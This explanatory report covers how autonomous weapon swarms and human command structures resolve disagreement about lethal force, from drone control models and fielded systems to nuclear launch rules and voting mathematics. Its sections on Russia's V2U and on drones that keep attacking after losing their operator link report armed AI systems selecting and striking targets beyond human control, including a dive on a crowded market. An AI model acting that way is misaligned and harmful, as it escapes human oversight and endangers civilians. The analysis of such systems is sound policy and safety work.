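# How groups of autonomous weapons and AI agents settle disagreement about using lethal force

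## What do armed machines disagree about, and who settles it today?

Armed machines working in a group disagree about using force, in a technical sense, when several of them observe the same scene, their software returns different answers, and the group can act on only one. The machines may be drones, missiles, ships or software agents, and people often share the decision with them. Engineers and commanders choose in advance how the group will turn several answers into one action. Few writers have treated this as a subject of its own, so most of the evidence comes from related work on drone swarms, the law of autonomous weapons, and how people have settled similar disputes.

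Most governments and many of their critics define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and take the US Defense Department's wording as its model. They point out that it covers missile interceptors, missiles that home on radar, and even landmines. A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it can attack without waiting for the operator.

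### One vehicle, three drones

Suppose three drones circle a crossroads and film the same vehicle. The recognition software on two of them labels it a military truck, but the third drone, filming from the other side of the road, labels it an ambulance. Each drone is a unit, a member of the group that shares the decision. The attack they might make is an engagement, which runs from the decision to fire to its effect. The drones adjust their behaviour to one another by radio, so they are a swarm in the everyday sense. If the group fires and the vehicle really is an ambulance, that is a wrongful attack. The group might instead hold back because the third drone's software mistook a red tarpaulin for a red cross, which would be a missed threat.

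The drones in this case identify the object differently. Its identity is a matter of fact, so a lower pass or a better camera might resolve the disagreement.

All three drones might instead identify the object as a military truck, but the truck is parked against the wall of a clinic. One drone's software estimates that two people are nearby, another's estimates nine, and the rules of engagement (a force's orders on when and how its members may use force) set a limit between those numbers. The drones identify the object the same way but still disagree about whether the rules permit an attack. Even with identical counts, they could disagree if they belonged to two allies with different orders.

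Even when nobody doubts that a truck on an empty road is a fair target, there may still be disagreement about which drone should attack it. One may be nearest, another may carry a heavier warhead, and a third may be low on battery. A poor choice wastes a munition or time.

Drones can also disagree about authority. One operator may have ordered the group to attack while another ordered it to hold, or the last order may have arrived just before the radio link failed. Someone must have decided beforehand whose orders the drones must follow, because more information about the truck will not resolve either case.

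A decision rule turns the units' separate judgments into one choice. A common one is the threshold rule, under which a group of n units attacks if at least k of them vote to attack. With n = 3 and k = 2, the drones fire on the disputed vehicle, while with k = 3 they hold fire because every drone has a veto, the power to stop an attack that the others favour. The group also needs a default, the action it takes when no decision comes in time. How much safety a high threshold adds depends on the mathematics of voting and above all on shared error, a mistake that several units make together because they have the same sensors, software or data. The two drones that returned "military truck" may agree only because they run the same program and have the same blind angle.

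### Four ways to command a swarm

*Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) lists four models for controlling a swarm, from the most centralized to the least. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman then at the Center for a New American Security, was writing about coordination in general. The ambulance example is not his, but it shows how differently the four models treat a unit that disagrees.

Under centralized control, every unit reports to a central planner, which assigns each unit its task. The three drones send in their images, so the planner can respond to the disagreement by favouring the clearest view, ordering another look or asking a person. This takes bandwidth, and Scharre adds that detailed central plans can prove brittle when the battlefield changes quickly. If the drones send only their labels to save bandwidth, the planner has little information beyond the two-to-one split.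 It may even assign the attack to the drone that returned "ambulance", if that drone is nearest.

In hierarchical control, "squad" agents direct the individual units, and higher-level controllers direct the squads. The squad agent receives three readings and reports one, "military truck", to the level above. A commander two levels above won't learn that the readings differed unless the designers made the report include this. If one of the three drones also serves as the squad agent, the outcome may depend on which drone it is.

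In coordination by consensus, the units communicate with one another and settle on an answer by vote or auction. Scharre saw a use for it where the links between units carry little data. In a vote, the group attacks or holds depending on k, as described above. In an auction, each unit computes a bid for a task from factors such as distance, fuel and payload, and the best bid wins. If the task is to attack, the drone whose software returned "ambulance" bids nothing, the other two bid high, and one of them attacks. A drone with an empty battery would also bid nothing, so the objection can't be identified from the bids.

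In emergent coordination, units send no messages about the target. They react to what their neighbours do or to changes in their surroundings. If the rule is to follow a diving neighbour, the other two drones may follow the first one to dive, including the one that identified the vehicle as an ambulance. If the rule is to attack only what a drone has itself identified, the dissenting drone does not dive, but this does not stop the others. Scharre credited such swarms with fast reactions and with being very hard to jam or hijack as a whole, but warned that their specific actions would not necessarily be predictable.

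He expected armed forces to mix the models. In one of his examples, the units work out tactics by emergent coordination, central software handles the operational level, and people make the strategic decisions. In another, one person monitors the health of the vehicles, a second sets goals, and a third approves high-risk actions such as the use of force. In both examples, the swarm decides which units attack but not whether to attack. Most systems that armed forces have since fielded or demonstrated divide the work roughly this way.

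### Settled before launch

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile entered service more than 20 years ago. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times article reprinted from The Economist, places it at the simplest end of swarming. Aircraft can fire Brimstones in salvos, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second the next-highest, and so on, so that they do not all hit the same tank. *MBDA’s Brimstone Missile Destroys Multiple Attack Craft* (Al Defaiya, 2013) describes a 2013 sea trial in which three missiles from one launcher each acquired a different boat at a range of four to five kilometres. All three scored direct hits, one of them on a boat moving at about 20 knots.

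A person decides beforehand what the missiles may hit. In the direct mode, the pilot selects the target with a sight on the aircraft, according to Think Defence. In the indirect mode, used for targets out of view, the missile searches a pre-programmed "kill box" for vehicles and its algorithms evaluate the radar images, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). No missile in this scheme checks another's identification. Whoever drew the box judged that the vehicles inside it would be fair targets. If an ambulance drives in afterwards, whether it is hit depends on the recognition algorithm of the single missile that finds it. The weapon is still spreading, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Defence announced clearances for the current version on Britain's Protector drone.

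The US Air Force's Golden Horde programme modified small glide bombs so that they could communicate after release. *Autonomous collaborative weapons*, by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, describes how the laboratory in charge limited what the bombs could decide. They worked from a list of approved "plays", set behaviours that a group could switch on or off when it met predefined conditions. People fixed the targets, the plays and the rules of engagement before the flight, and the laboratory said that no machine learning selected or changed a target. It called the weapons semi-autonomous for these reasons.

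In tests in December 2020, two bombs failed to engage the correct target because of software problems. In February 2021, four appeared to hit the intended one. If both December bombs had the same fault, no exchange between them would have caught it. The programme then moved towards simulation. Project Ploughshares doubted that people would keep the same control if later versions could switch targets based on their own sensor data. With that ability, two bombs could begin to disagree about more than their order.

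### Settled by an operator

Combat use has come mainly from Ukraine. *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, describes missions using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer. A typical mission sends a reconnaissance drone and two small bombers against a Russian trench. An operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones settle among themselves which bomber drops its bombs and when. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight. The software lets three people run a mission that would otherwise take nine.

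Swarmer says a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. What the human is deciding depends on when they give the command. If the operator gives it after looking at the scout's picture, they have judged the trench itself, but if they give it along with the search zone, they have judged only the zone, and the software finds the trench. The Journal's description fits either case. The Straits Times reports that the operator finds the target with the scout, and the bombers then engage automatically.

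There is less doubt about who chooses the targets in Pasika, a system from Sine Engineering in Lviv. The drones navigate on their own to an area and orbit there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive the instruction to strike targets that the operator has identified. Resilience Media likewise describes one operator commanding a group that the software keeps together. With Pasika, the ambulance dispute could arise only as the operator's own doubt about whether to strike.

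The American company Auterion has shown the division of labour in the most detail. In early 2026 the Pentagon released video of a test in its Swarm Forge programme in which one soldier supervised three drones as they attacked three separate targets with live munitions. According to Chip.pl's *Trzy cele zwalczone jednocześnie po raz pierwszy w historii* (2026), a Polish report on the test, Auterion's software runs on every drone and organizes the attacks by set priorities. The company's chief executive told The Economist that if one drone is lost, another takes over its target. If the operator's link fails completely, each drone carries on with its task, so the default is to attack.

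InternetUA's *Як виглядає рій дронів-убивць зблизька* (2026), retelling a Bloomberg report, describes a later demonstration in Maryland against a working Cold War tank. The operator selected five patches of pixels on the tank in the lead drone's image, lifted a red safety cover and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own and struck the tank one after another with chalk charges. Each drone tracked its patch of pixels and would have followed it if the tank moved. It would have tracked a patch on an ambulance just as steadily, so the choice of target depended entirely on the operator.

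On 28 April 2026, Britain tested a swarm of eight quadcopters near Usk, in Wales. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) reports that a consortium led by Applied Intuition UK had won the contract that February. Each drone had a standby pilot for safety during the trial. In operational use, software would control the swarm, but humans would still decide on lethal force. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) reports that two scouts flew ahead and the rest tracked the targets. According to izvestia.kiev.ua, the swarm made a simulated bombing run on a mock armoured column after the operator gave permission.

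In a group like this, one person answers one yes-or-no question. The designers decide whether that person's screen also shows that one drone in eight returned a different label. How well a single operator can judge for eight machines, or eighty, is a separate problem. The machines had much the same role when Australian, American and British soldiers flew swarms over Salisbury Plain in an experiment the Australian Department of Defence (2026) described in June. The drones flew to a location and their software divided the sector among them.

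American plans are similar but larger in scale. The US military used its cheap LUCAS attack drones in large numbers against Iran in 2026, and the company Shield AI is to add its Hivemind software to them. HuffPost Greece's *Φονικά σμήνη ιπτάμενων ρομπότ* describes the planned final demonstration, in which one operator directs a leader and the other drones follow. In Scharre's terms, this is a short hierarchy, and the followers' readings of a target would matter only if the leader used them.

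The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is meant to direct all such groups. The Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026) announced a contest in January, with $100 million in prizes, for software that translates a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into action by fleets of machines from different makers. The general then in charge said in ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* that commanders would state the effects, limits, timing and priorities they want. The contest was still running and its results were unpublished when the department announced progress on 19 November 2026, in a statement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

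NextGen Defense lists requirements for the fleet, including that it stay within constraints set by the operator and fuse data from all its vehicles in real time. If an aerial drone reports a truck and a ground robot reports an ambulance, software has to merge the two reports and could drop the ambulance. The commander who asked in plain language for the road to be cleared may see only the merged result. For a related reason, CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software agents whose actions can lead to a kill. A definition that covers only the drone or the missile would leave out the software that makes the lethal decision.

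### When software picks the target

Two systems challenge the idea that people or fixed lists still settle whether to attack. The milder case is a Swedish drone from BAE Systems Bofors' ALMA programme. In January 2026 it found several objects on a snow-covered range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that people had set the mission and its limits and started the system, and that a pilot with a continuous link stood by but did not intervene. No disagreement between machines could arise because there was only one drone. But the drone's ranking determined the target, a choice that an operator makes for Pasika, and a second ALMA drone with a different view of the same objects could have ranked them differently.

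Russia's V2U is a small winged attack drone with a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Its onboard computer searches for targets and selects them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in examples intercepted in June and July 2025, but no external communication system in those from October and November. Without a link, nobody can confirm the drone's target or recall it.

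V2Us in a group apparently coordinate by watching each other. The Straits Times describes drones with wings in different colours. In its account, a red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, with the orange drone taking over if its camera shows that the red one has missed. A drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move up out of turn, and the drones behind may follow it. CSIS says the purpose of the wing markings is an inference it cannot confirm. If the inference is right, V2Us use cameras to apply something close to Brimstone's priority rule, and the drones are again settling the order of attack among themselves.

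The V2U's targets seem to come from a list. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* describes the drone searching for matches to pre-loaded images of tanks, artillery, rocket launchers and air defences. If so, the V2U is like a long-range Brimstone missile that no one can call off. An attack at Velykyi Burluk in May 2025 does not fit this description well. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, seven V2Us formed a circle above the village and reportedly dived on a cluster of cars and people in the market place. CSIS concludes that the drones left a planned mission when they detected the gathering, and treats this as a decision made by the drones as a group.

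That conclusion rests on how the drones flew, and observers on the ground cannot see why a drone turns. The attack also came before the summer, when intercepted drones still contained modems, so human involvement is hard to rule out. Even so, the attack is the strongest evidence against the more reassuring account. If CSIS is right, seven armed drones converged on a market and nothing in the group held any of them back. CSIS also says the software recognizes things by contrast, shape and motion, not by what they mean, which is hard to reconcile with the account of matched images. A drone with such software could not cast the ambulance vote because it would have no category for ambulances.

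Machines now decide which of them attacks, and often when and in what order. They rarely disagree about whether to attack because their designers have left them little occasion to, though the designers have done this in two very different ways. With Pasika or the British drones, a person makes the choice for the whole group. With the V2U, each drone's own detection appears to be enough, and no other drone can veto the attack. Swarmer falls between the two, depending on when the operator decides. These accounts come largely from manufacturers, armed forces and, for the V2U, the enemy's technicians, so the actual decision rules may differ from those described.

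In the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), Burak Oktenli sees something like a threshold rule in the war in Ukraine. He finds three patterns: small teams that engage only when every member's own targeting threshold is met, large operations that succeed if enough drones get through, and packages in which one lead element decides for the rest. The small teams come closest to a unanimous vote on whether to attack. But his examples date from early in the war and relied on explicit human confirmations, so the votes came largely from people. In the large operations, the threshold measures success and has no bearing on permission to attack. His main claim still fits the machines well. He argues that engineers and commanders set the rule for combining decisions at design time, and that a commander cannot afterwards find a human decision that the design never required.

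In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (August 2026), Michael Carey thinks that human approval of each strike is already "effectively dead" in Ukraine, because jamming cuts the links to operators and attacks come too fast for people to keep up. He proposes that commanders choose a program for the weapons in advance and divide the battlefield into cells, each with a limit on machine autonomy that expires after a set time. The limit would be lower near a hospital. When the time ran out, a weapon would switch to its most restrictive mode, unlike a drone that keeps going after losing its link. The scheme would protect an ambulance parked at a clinic, but it would not help one on an open road in a cell that someone had marked as free of civilians that morning.

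### Has anyone fielded a true swarm?

Specialists disagree about whether any of these groups counts as a swarm. Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, argue that Ukraine already uses swarm systems and that NATO must follow quickly. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, wrote in July 2026 that nobody had used swarms on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* gives his preferred term for current technology, "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". A large group of drones is not necessarily a swarm. Russian commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front in March 2026, but The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role.

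*Drones Aren't Swarming Yet — But They Could* (Bates and Quick, 2025) takes the strictest view of what counts as a swarm. In a true swarm, they say, the members continuously agree on a shared picture of the world and decide jointly what to do next, without a central controller. This excludes a hundred drones under one operator, as well as a leader with followers. After interviewing at least a hundred specialists, Bates and Quick had seen no true swarm anywhere. Emma Bates runs a company that licenses software of this type, so she has a commercial interest in concluding that true swarms don't exist yet. Her definition is still the useful one for disputes about force, because it distinguishes a swarm from a crowd of drones by whether the members settle conflicting observations among themselves.

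Much of the disagreement over whether swarms exist is about what "swarm" means. Swarmer's drones coordinate, which is enough under a loose definition. Under the strict definition, saying that no swarm exists amounts to saying that nobody has yet fielded a group that can reliably reconcile "truck" with "ambulance" on its own. Bates and Quick imagine such a group, in which 500 drones assess the situation together, assign targets one to one, and use short-range links to keep their shared information consistent while the enemy jams every channel back to their operators. Under that jamming, the three drones at the crossroads would have to decide among themselves whether the vehicle is an ambulance.

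## How do armed forces settle disagreement among people about firing?

Armed forces had rules for settling disagreements about firing long before they had drones that could disagree about a target. The rules differ most in how they treat silence. A nuclear missile crew that doesn't answer an order doesn't count toward the number needed for a launch, and a coalition jet may not bomb until its own country's team has approved the target. But a US Navy commander who doesn't answer a subordinate's report has in effect agreed to the attack.

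### Two keys, two crews

The US Air Force keeps its Minuteman III nuclear missiles in silos, in squadrons of fifty. Each squadron has five underground launch control centres, with two officers in each. In *The myth of the big red button*, a public-affairs article from the missile base in Wyoming, Wiese gives the Air Force's two aims for the system: "positive control", the ability to launch on the president's order despite any obstacles, and "nuclear surety", the ability to prevent a launch without that order.

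A missile launch would start with a coded message over the control centre's loudspeaker. Both officers check it against a sealed code and must agree that it is genuine before they open a small red safe and take one key each, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, which describes a control centre that is now a historic site. The crew must also enter a code to enable the missile. At the end of a countdown, the two officers turn their keys together. The switches at the historic site are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. With the current equipment, the crew must turn a key and three other switches at the same moment. The Albuquerque Journal reported from a demonstration in California that the two operators use both hands to do this.

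All this produces one launch vote. The crew can send it to any number of missiles in its squadron, according to the 20th Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The missiles launch only if a second vote arrives from a different crew or from an airborne command post. This is a threshold rule with k = 2, in which each voter is a pair of people who must both agree.

The Air Force needs the rule to guard against both launches without an order and refusals to carry one out. Suppose there are n crews of two and the missiles need k votes. Leaving aside the codes and the aircraft, a launch without an order takes 2k people, because both members of k crews must take part. Blocking an ordered launch takes n − k + 1 people, because one refusal cancels a crew's vote and the refusers must leave fewer than k crews willing. With five crews and k = 2, either takes four people.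 If one crew's vote were enough, two people could launch without an order. Requiring all five votes would raise that number to ten, but any one officer could then block an ordered launch.

Besides withholding its vote, a crew can send a signal that inhibits a launch, which protects against a rogue crew elsewhere in the squadron. A single disloyal or frightened crew could use the same signal to stop a launch that the president had ordered, so several centres together can override that crew's centre, according to Wiese. The article gives no figure for how many are needed. If every crew in the complex were compromised, the Air Force could still launch by radio from the airborne command post, provided the missiles were in a mode to accept its signal.

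The equipment counts signals regardless of the motives behind them, so the Air Force also screens the people through its Personnel Reliability Program. The program looks for officers who might launch without an order or might not turn their keys when ordered.

Cancelling a launch requires a working connection to the missile, whereas an officer can withhold a vote by leaving a key unturned, even with every cable cut. In October 2010, a group of missiles in Wyoming dropped off the network. A former launch officer wrote in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the control centres had lost their ability to detect and cancel an unauthorized launch attempt. He also thought that the launch-ready posture put more weight on being able to fire than on preventing an accident.

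These officers judge whether the order is genuine, not whether the attack is a good idea, so their dispute is about authority, like that of the drones with conflicting orders. Every crew also receives the same order, and if the president gives it because of a false alarm, it is still genuine and passes every check. Blair (2018), a nuclear-policy researcher at Princeton, warned that nobody could veto or stop such an order. During the Cold War, the Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Under the two-person rule, he could act on that doubt only by refusing to launch, and the override and the other crews were there so that the launch could go ahead without him.

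### The red card

In a coalition air campaign, a central headquarters under American leadership assigns targets to jets from several countries, whose governments may have agreed to the campaign on different terms. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Saugmann, 2019) describes how these countries keep control of their own aircraft. Over about two decades, contributing states came to send a "red card holder" team along with the mechanics and other support staff. Headquarters proposes a strike, the national team examines it, and the country's jet may attack only if the team approves. This account draws on interviews with Danish team members, so other countries' teams may work differently.

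A summary of the study from Utrecht University describes the team as legal and intelligence experts who consider whether they are allowed to strike the target, whether they want to, and whether they can with the weapons available. A legal target can therefore still get a red card because the government does not want its air force to hit it. Guided weapons have made the job more important, because commanders have more ways to attack and governments now specify in detailed mandates which are acceptable.

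A Danish jet strikes only if both the headquarters and the Danish team approve, so it does not strike while the team has yet to answer. The target may still be hit, because nothing in the rule prevents the headquarters from offering the same building to another country's air force, and that country's approval would then be enough. If five countries have suitable jets nearby, the building is safe only if all five refuse.

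Besides catching mistakes about the facts, the teams can reveal disagreements about the rules. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) lists reservations from member states that disagree with parts of the text. Under the NATO text, a hospital that the enemy also uses as a command post keeps its protected status for as long as it treats patients. The United States rejected this wording because it holds that an object loses that status through military use, even if it still works as a hospital. An American team and a team following the NATO text could therefore agree on everything in a video and still disagree about whether the hospital is protected. The United States also reserved the right to follow its own doctrine on what counts as a target when it takes part in NATO targeting.

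NATO removed the term "red card holder" from the 2021 edition of the doctrine, along with references to "vetting", which it calls a national responsibility. The list of changes gives no reason for removing "red card holder". The edition still requires targeting to comply with the laws of the countries that contribute troops, and has a section on national approvals. The practice probably continues, since a government can refuse to let its own pilots strike whether or not NATO has a title for the officer who delivers the refusal.

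### Silence as consent

A US Navy fleet may have to deal with aircraft, submarines and missiles at once, spread over a large area of sea, and one admiral can't approve every response. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for maritime operations, the officer in tactical command delegates defence against each kind of threat to a subordinate. One may be responsible for defence against aircraft and missiles, another against submarines and another against surface ships.

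Armed forces plan their responses to likely threats beforehand. When a threat appears, the subordinate takes the required action without delay and keeps the senior officer informed. The senior officer can forbid any particular action. The Navy calls this command by negation, and its allies call it command by veto. If the air defence commander reports that a ship is about to fire on an approaching aircraft and hears nothing back, the ship fires.

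The subordinate may start an attack without waiting for approval, and the superior may stop it. As a threshold rule, this has k = 1, so one vote is enough to fire, but one person who outranks the voter has a veto. The veto is useful only if the superior has time to object between the report and the shot. The superior has that time when a helicopter has been following a submarine for an hour, but may not when a missile is a few miles away and the subordinate reports and fires almost at once.

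Some decisions fall outside the rule. The senior officer keeps close control over attacks on targets ashore and over certain operations to secure the sea. A "coordinator", who manages a shared resource such as helicopters, carries out instructions but may not start anything independently. The doctrine also prevents one kind of dispute between equals by letting several commanders control different weapons and sensors on one ship but only one of them control where the ship goes.

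A senior officer who stays silent may have read the report and agreed, or may never have received it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept this ambiguity, and they expect command by negation to be especially useful when an enemy is jamming the radios. A fleet that had to wait for permission would stop defending itself as soon as it lost contact. However, losing contact also means that the senior officer can no longer veto an action. Auterion's drones follow a similar default, though their operator has already chosen the targets.

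Officers disagree about how much freedom the rule gives. The Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command and Cross-domain Synergy* treats the Navy's arrangement as one form of mission command, in which leaders state the goal and let subordinates work out how to achieve it, but says nuclear weapons need more detailed control. Schaub (2017), an Army major writing at the Naval War College, argues in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* that the two are not the same. He accepts that both let subordinates act independently, but says this is only one point of comparison and that Navy doctrine adds needless burdens to each decision. He argues in part that commanders can respond to uncertainty by gathering more information or by learning to act with less. A superior can veto only what they know about, so a meaningful veto requires a steady flow of reports and someone with time to read them.

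### One aircraft, two labels

A commander deciding whether to fire on an aircraft usually relies on a picture combined from many radars. American and allied ships, aircraft and missile batteries share this picture over Link 16 (also called TADIL J by US forces), a jam-resistant data network. Each object in the picture is called a "track" and has a position and an identity, such as friend or hostile. Two ships may report different positions or identities for the same aircraft.

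Public doctrine explains well how the network handles position. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000) describes a track quality score, which runs from 0 to 15 on Link 16. The top score requires a position accurate to better than 50 feet, and a track from a unit without its own sensor data gets zero. On the older link that ships used alongside it, the score depends on the sensor's accuracy, the age of its last reading, the object's speed and how well the reporting unit knows its own position. When several units hold the same track, the one with the best score generally reports it for everyone. A later manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff also describes handling this with rules on reporting responsibility and with algorithms that work out whether two tracks are the same object.

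A unit can know exactly where an aircraft is and be wrong about what it is, so a high score doesn't mean the label is right. The Air Land Sea Application Center lists a message for labels called an IFF difference report. IFF, or identification friend or foe, is the system by which a radar queries an aircraft's transponder, so the message presumably lets one unit report that its reading conflicts with another's. Units on the network also broadcast their own encrypted identity and position, which should prevent many disputes about friendly forces. These broadcasts don't help identify an airliner, which isn't on the network.

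Any remaining conflict goes to a person, the joint interface control officer, who manages the shared networks with authority from the force commander and resolves what the guide calls track management issues. The guide and the later manual both leave the detailed procedures to separate publications. Neither explains whose label takes precedence, or whether the aircraft counts by default as friendly, hostile or unknown while the officer is deciding. The public description of this arrangement is therefore the least complete of the four.

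The guide shows how operators could lose track of where a dissenting label came from. In 2000, some ships still had older displays, and their computers translated Link 16 messages into an older format. The translation lost some of the content, and operators could no longer tell which link a message had come from. Patriot air defence batteries tracked every radar return in their area and had no means of matching tracks by hand, so they could flood other units' systems without the Patriot crews knowing. In both cases, software had already altered the picture that people used to weigh conflicting reports.

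### The argument aboard B-59

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, US Navy ships were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. The submarine had lost contact with Moscow, its batteries were low and the air inside was stifling. The Americans did not know that it carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-intelligence team on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered his crew to ready the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer.

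Orlov describes Savitsky consulting Maslennikov and others before surfacing. He does not describe the formal vote found in popular retellings, in which three officers had to agree, two wanted to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. The submariners also remembered their standing orders differently, including whether a captain could use the weapon at all without permission from Moscow. Other veterans doubted that Savitsky had given the order. Arkhipov himself said in a 1997 talk that the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead, firing and dropping flares, and the captain could have mistaken this for an attack.

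The lesson of B-59 for decision rules depends on which version of events is right. If three officers had to consent, Arkhipov's veto worked as intended. If the decision was Savitsky's, a respected colleague of equal rank talked him out of firing, and no rule constrained him. The second reading fits Orlov's account better, though that account is one man's memory, published 40 years later.

### What machines could copy

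Engineers could build much of this into software. A group of drones can count votes, check that an order carries a valid code, send and override hold signals, and apply a default when a timer runs out. Software would also do some of this more reliably than people, who may turn a key early because they are frightened.

Placing two switches twelve feet apart works because one person can't reach both. That separation is harder to copy in autonomous systems. Two software agents on one computer, or two drones that accept commands from the same account, would be like one officer who could reach both switches. Designers would need separate processors and separate cryptographic keys, held by different people.

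The counting argument for missile crews also assumes that people go wrong one at a time. A conspirator has to persuade the second officer, then two more in another centre, and each may report the approach. If ten drones run the same program, someone who corrupts one software update controls all ten votes, so one conspirator is enough instead of 2k. The Air Force also has to watch each officer for signs of illness, debt or strain, whereas a test of one drone's software covers every copy, but any fault the test misses is in every copy too.

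Before a coalition mission, a government could load its red card into its drones as a list of forbidden targets and a default to hold fire unless the government approves. Software could check whether a weapon suits the target and, less dependably, whether the mandate allows the strike. Someone would still have to decide whether the government wants the strike and send that decision to the drones, because it is a political judgment that may change overnight.

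Rank carries over to drones only in part. Engineers can copy the formal side of command by negation by giving one drone's vote more weight or letting a lead drone overrule the others. But command by negation also relies on subordinate commanders whom the Navy chooses for their experience and who know what the admiral wants. The Joint Staff J7 paper quotes a senior officer who distinguishes earned trust from blind trust and says that a subordinate who has not shown competence in an area may not yet have earned trust. A heavier vote also doesn't reproduce what Arkhipov did in Orlov's account, where he changed the captain's mind rather than outvoting him.

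An officer who fires without asking also knows that an inquiry may follow, and that a wrongful attack could end a career or lead to a court martial. An officer who holds fire and loses the ship faces the same prospect. Fear of punishment therefore discourages both rash firing and rash refusal, even if the procedure doesn't mention it. A drone doesn't fear punishment, so designers who adopt command by negation have to supply that caution another way. For example, they could let it fire without waiting for an answer only at targets such as incoming missiles, and make it wait before attacking anything that might have people inside.

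## Does requiring agreement prevent wrongful attacks?

Designers can copy the missile crews' arrangement by making each drone's attack depend on the votes of other drones. This prevents wrongful attacks, but it also makes the group miss more threats. Voting works best when the drones make their mistakes independently, and the results for that case can be calculated. Evidence from AI models and two US Air Force simulations indicates how far real machines may fall short of those results.

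Suppose three drones like those at the crossroads each vote to attack 90% of the real targets they observe and, by mistake, 10% of the objects that are not targets. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so one drone's mistake about an object doesn't make another drone more likely to make a mistake about it. Assume also that every vote arrives, no enemy has tampered with the votes, and the drones apply the same rules and differ only over what the object is.

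### Counting votes

If each of n units votes to attack with probability q, the probability that at least k of them do so is

P(attack) = Σ C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Setting q to 0.1 gives the rate of wrongful attacks, and setting it to 0.9 gives the rate of attacks on real targets. With k = 2, for example, exactly two of the three drones can be wrong in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. All three are wrong with probability 0.001. The rate of wrongful attacks is therefore 3 × 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.028, or 2.8%.

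| Votes needed to attack | Non-targets attacked | Real targets attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 99.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 72.9% |

A single drone would attack 10% of non-targets. If any one of three drones can start an attack, as appears to be the case with Russia's V2U, the group is almost three times as likely as a single drone to attack a non-target. With majority voting, the group makes fewer wrongful attacks and misses fewer real targets than a single drone. Requiring unanimity makes wrongful attacks 28 times rarer than under majority voting, but the group then misses 27% of real targets, because any drone that fails to recognize a tank blocks the attack.

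Adding drones to the group can improve its accuracy more than requiring unanimity. If four of five drones must agree, the group attacks 0.05% of non-targets and 92% of real targets, and both rates are better than those of three drones that must be unanimous. Larger groups that require unanimity miss more real targets, and ten drones would all vote to attack only 35% of them. *Accuracy and Decision Time for Sequential Decision Aggregation* (2010) credits the engineer Varshney with a proof that threshold rules, which require a set number of votes, are best when the units' decisions are identical in quality. A designer with identical drones therefore only has to choose how many votes to require.

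In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet showed that, under certain assumptions, the probability that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises with the group's size and approaches certainty. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions: the voters choose between two options, are equally competent, are right more often than wrong, and err independently. O'Leary (2013), in *Models of Consensus for Multiple Agent Systems*, applied the theorem to software agents that send recommendations to a coordinator. If each agent is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time with three agents and 99.1% with five.

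The theorem also implies that when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If an enemy builds a decoy that fools each drone 70% of the time, it fools a majority of three drones 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90% of the time.

### One real target in twenty

These percentages describe how the drones vote when the object's identity is already known. A commander who sees the votes wants to know how likely the object is to be a real target, which also depends on how common real targets are.

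Suppose the drones examine 1,000 objects, of which 50 are real targets and 950 are other things, such as buses, tractors and ambulances. They vote unanimously to attack about 36 real targets and one other object, so an object they all vote to attack has a 97% chance of being a real target. They vote 2–1 to attack about 12 real targets and 26 other objects, so the chance after a 2–1 vote is only 32%. A lone drone would vote to attack 45 real targets and 95 other objects, which is also a 32% chance. The two chances are equal because the dissenting vote in a 2–1 split cancels one of the votes in favour.

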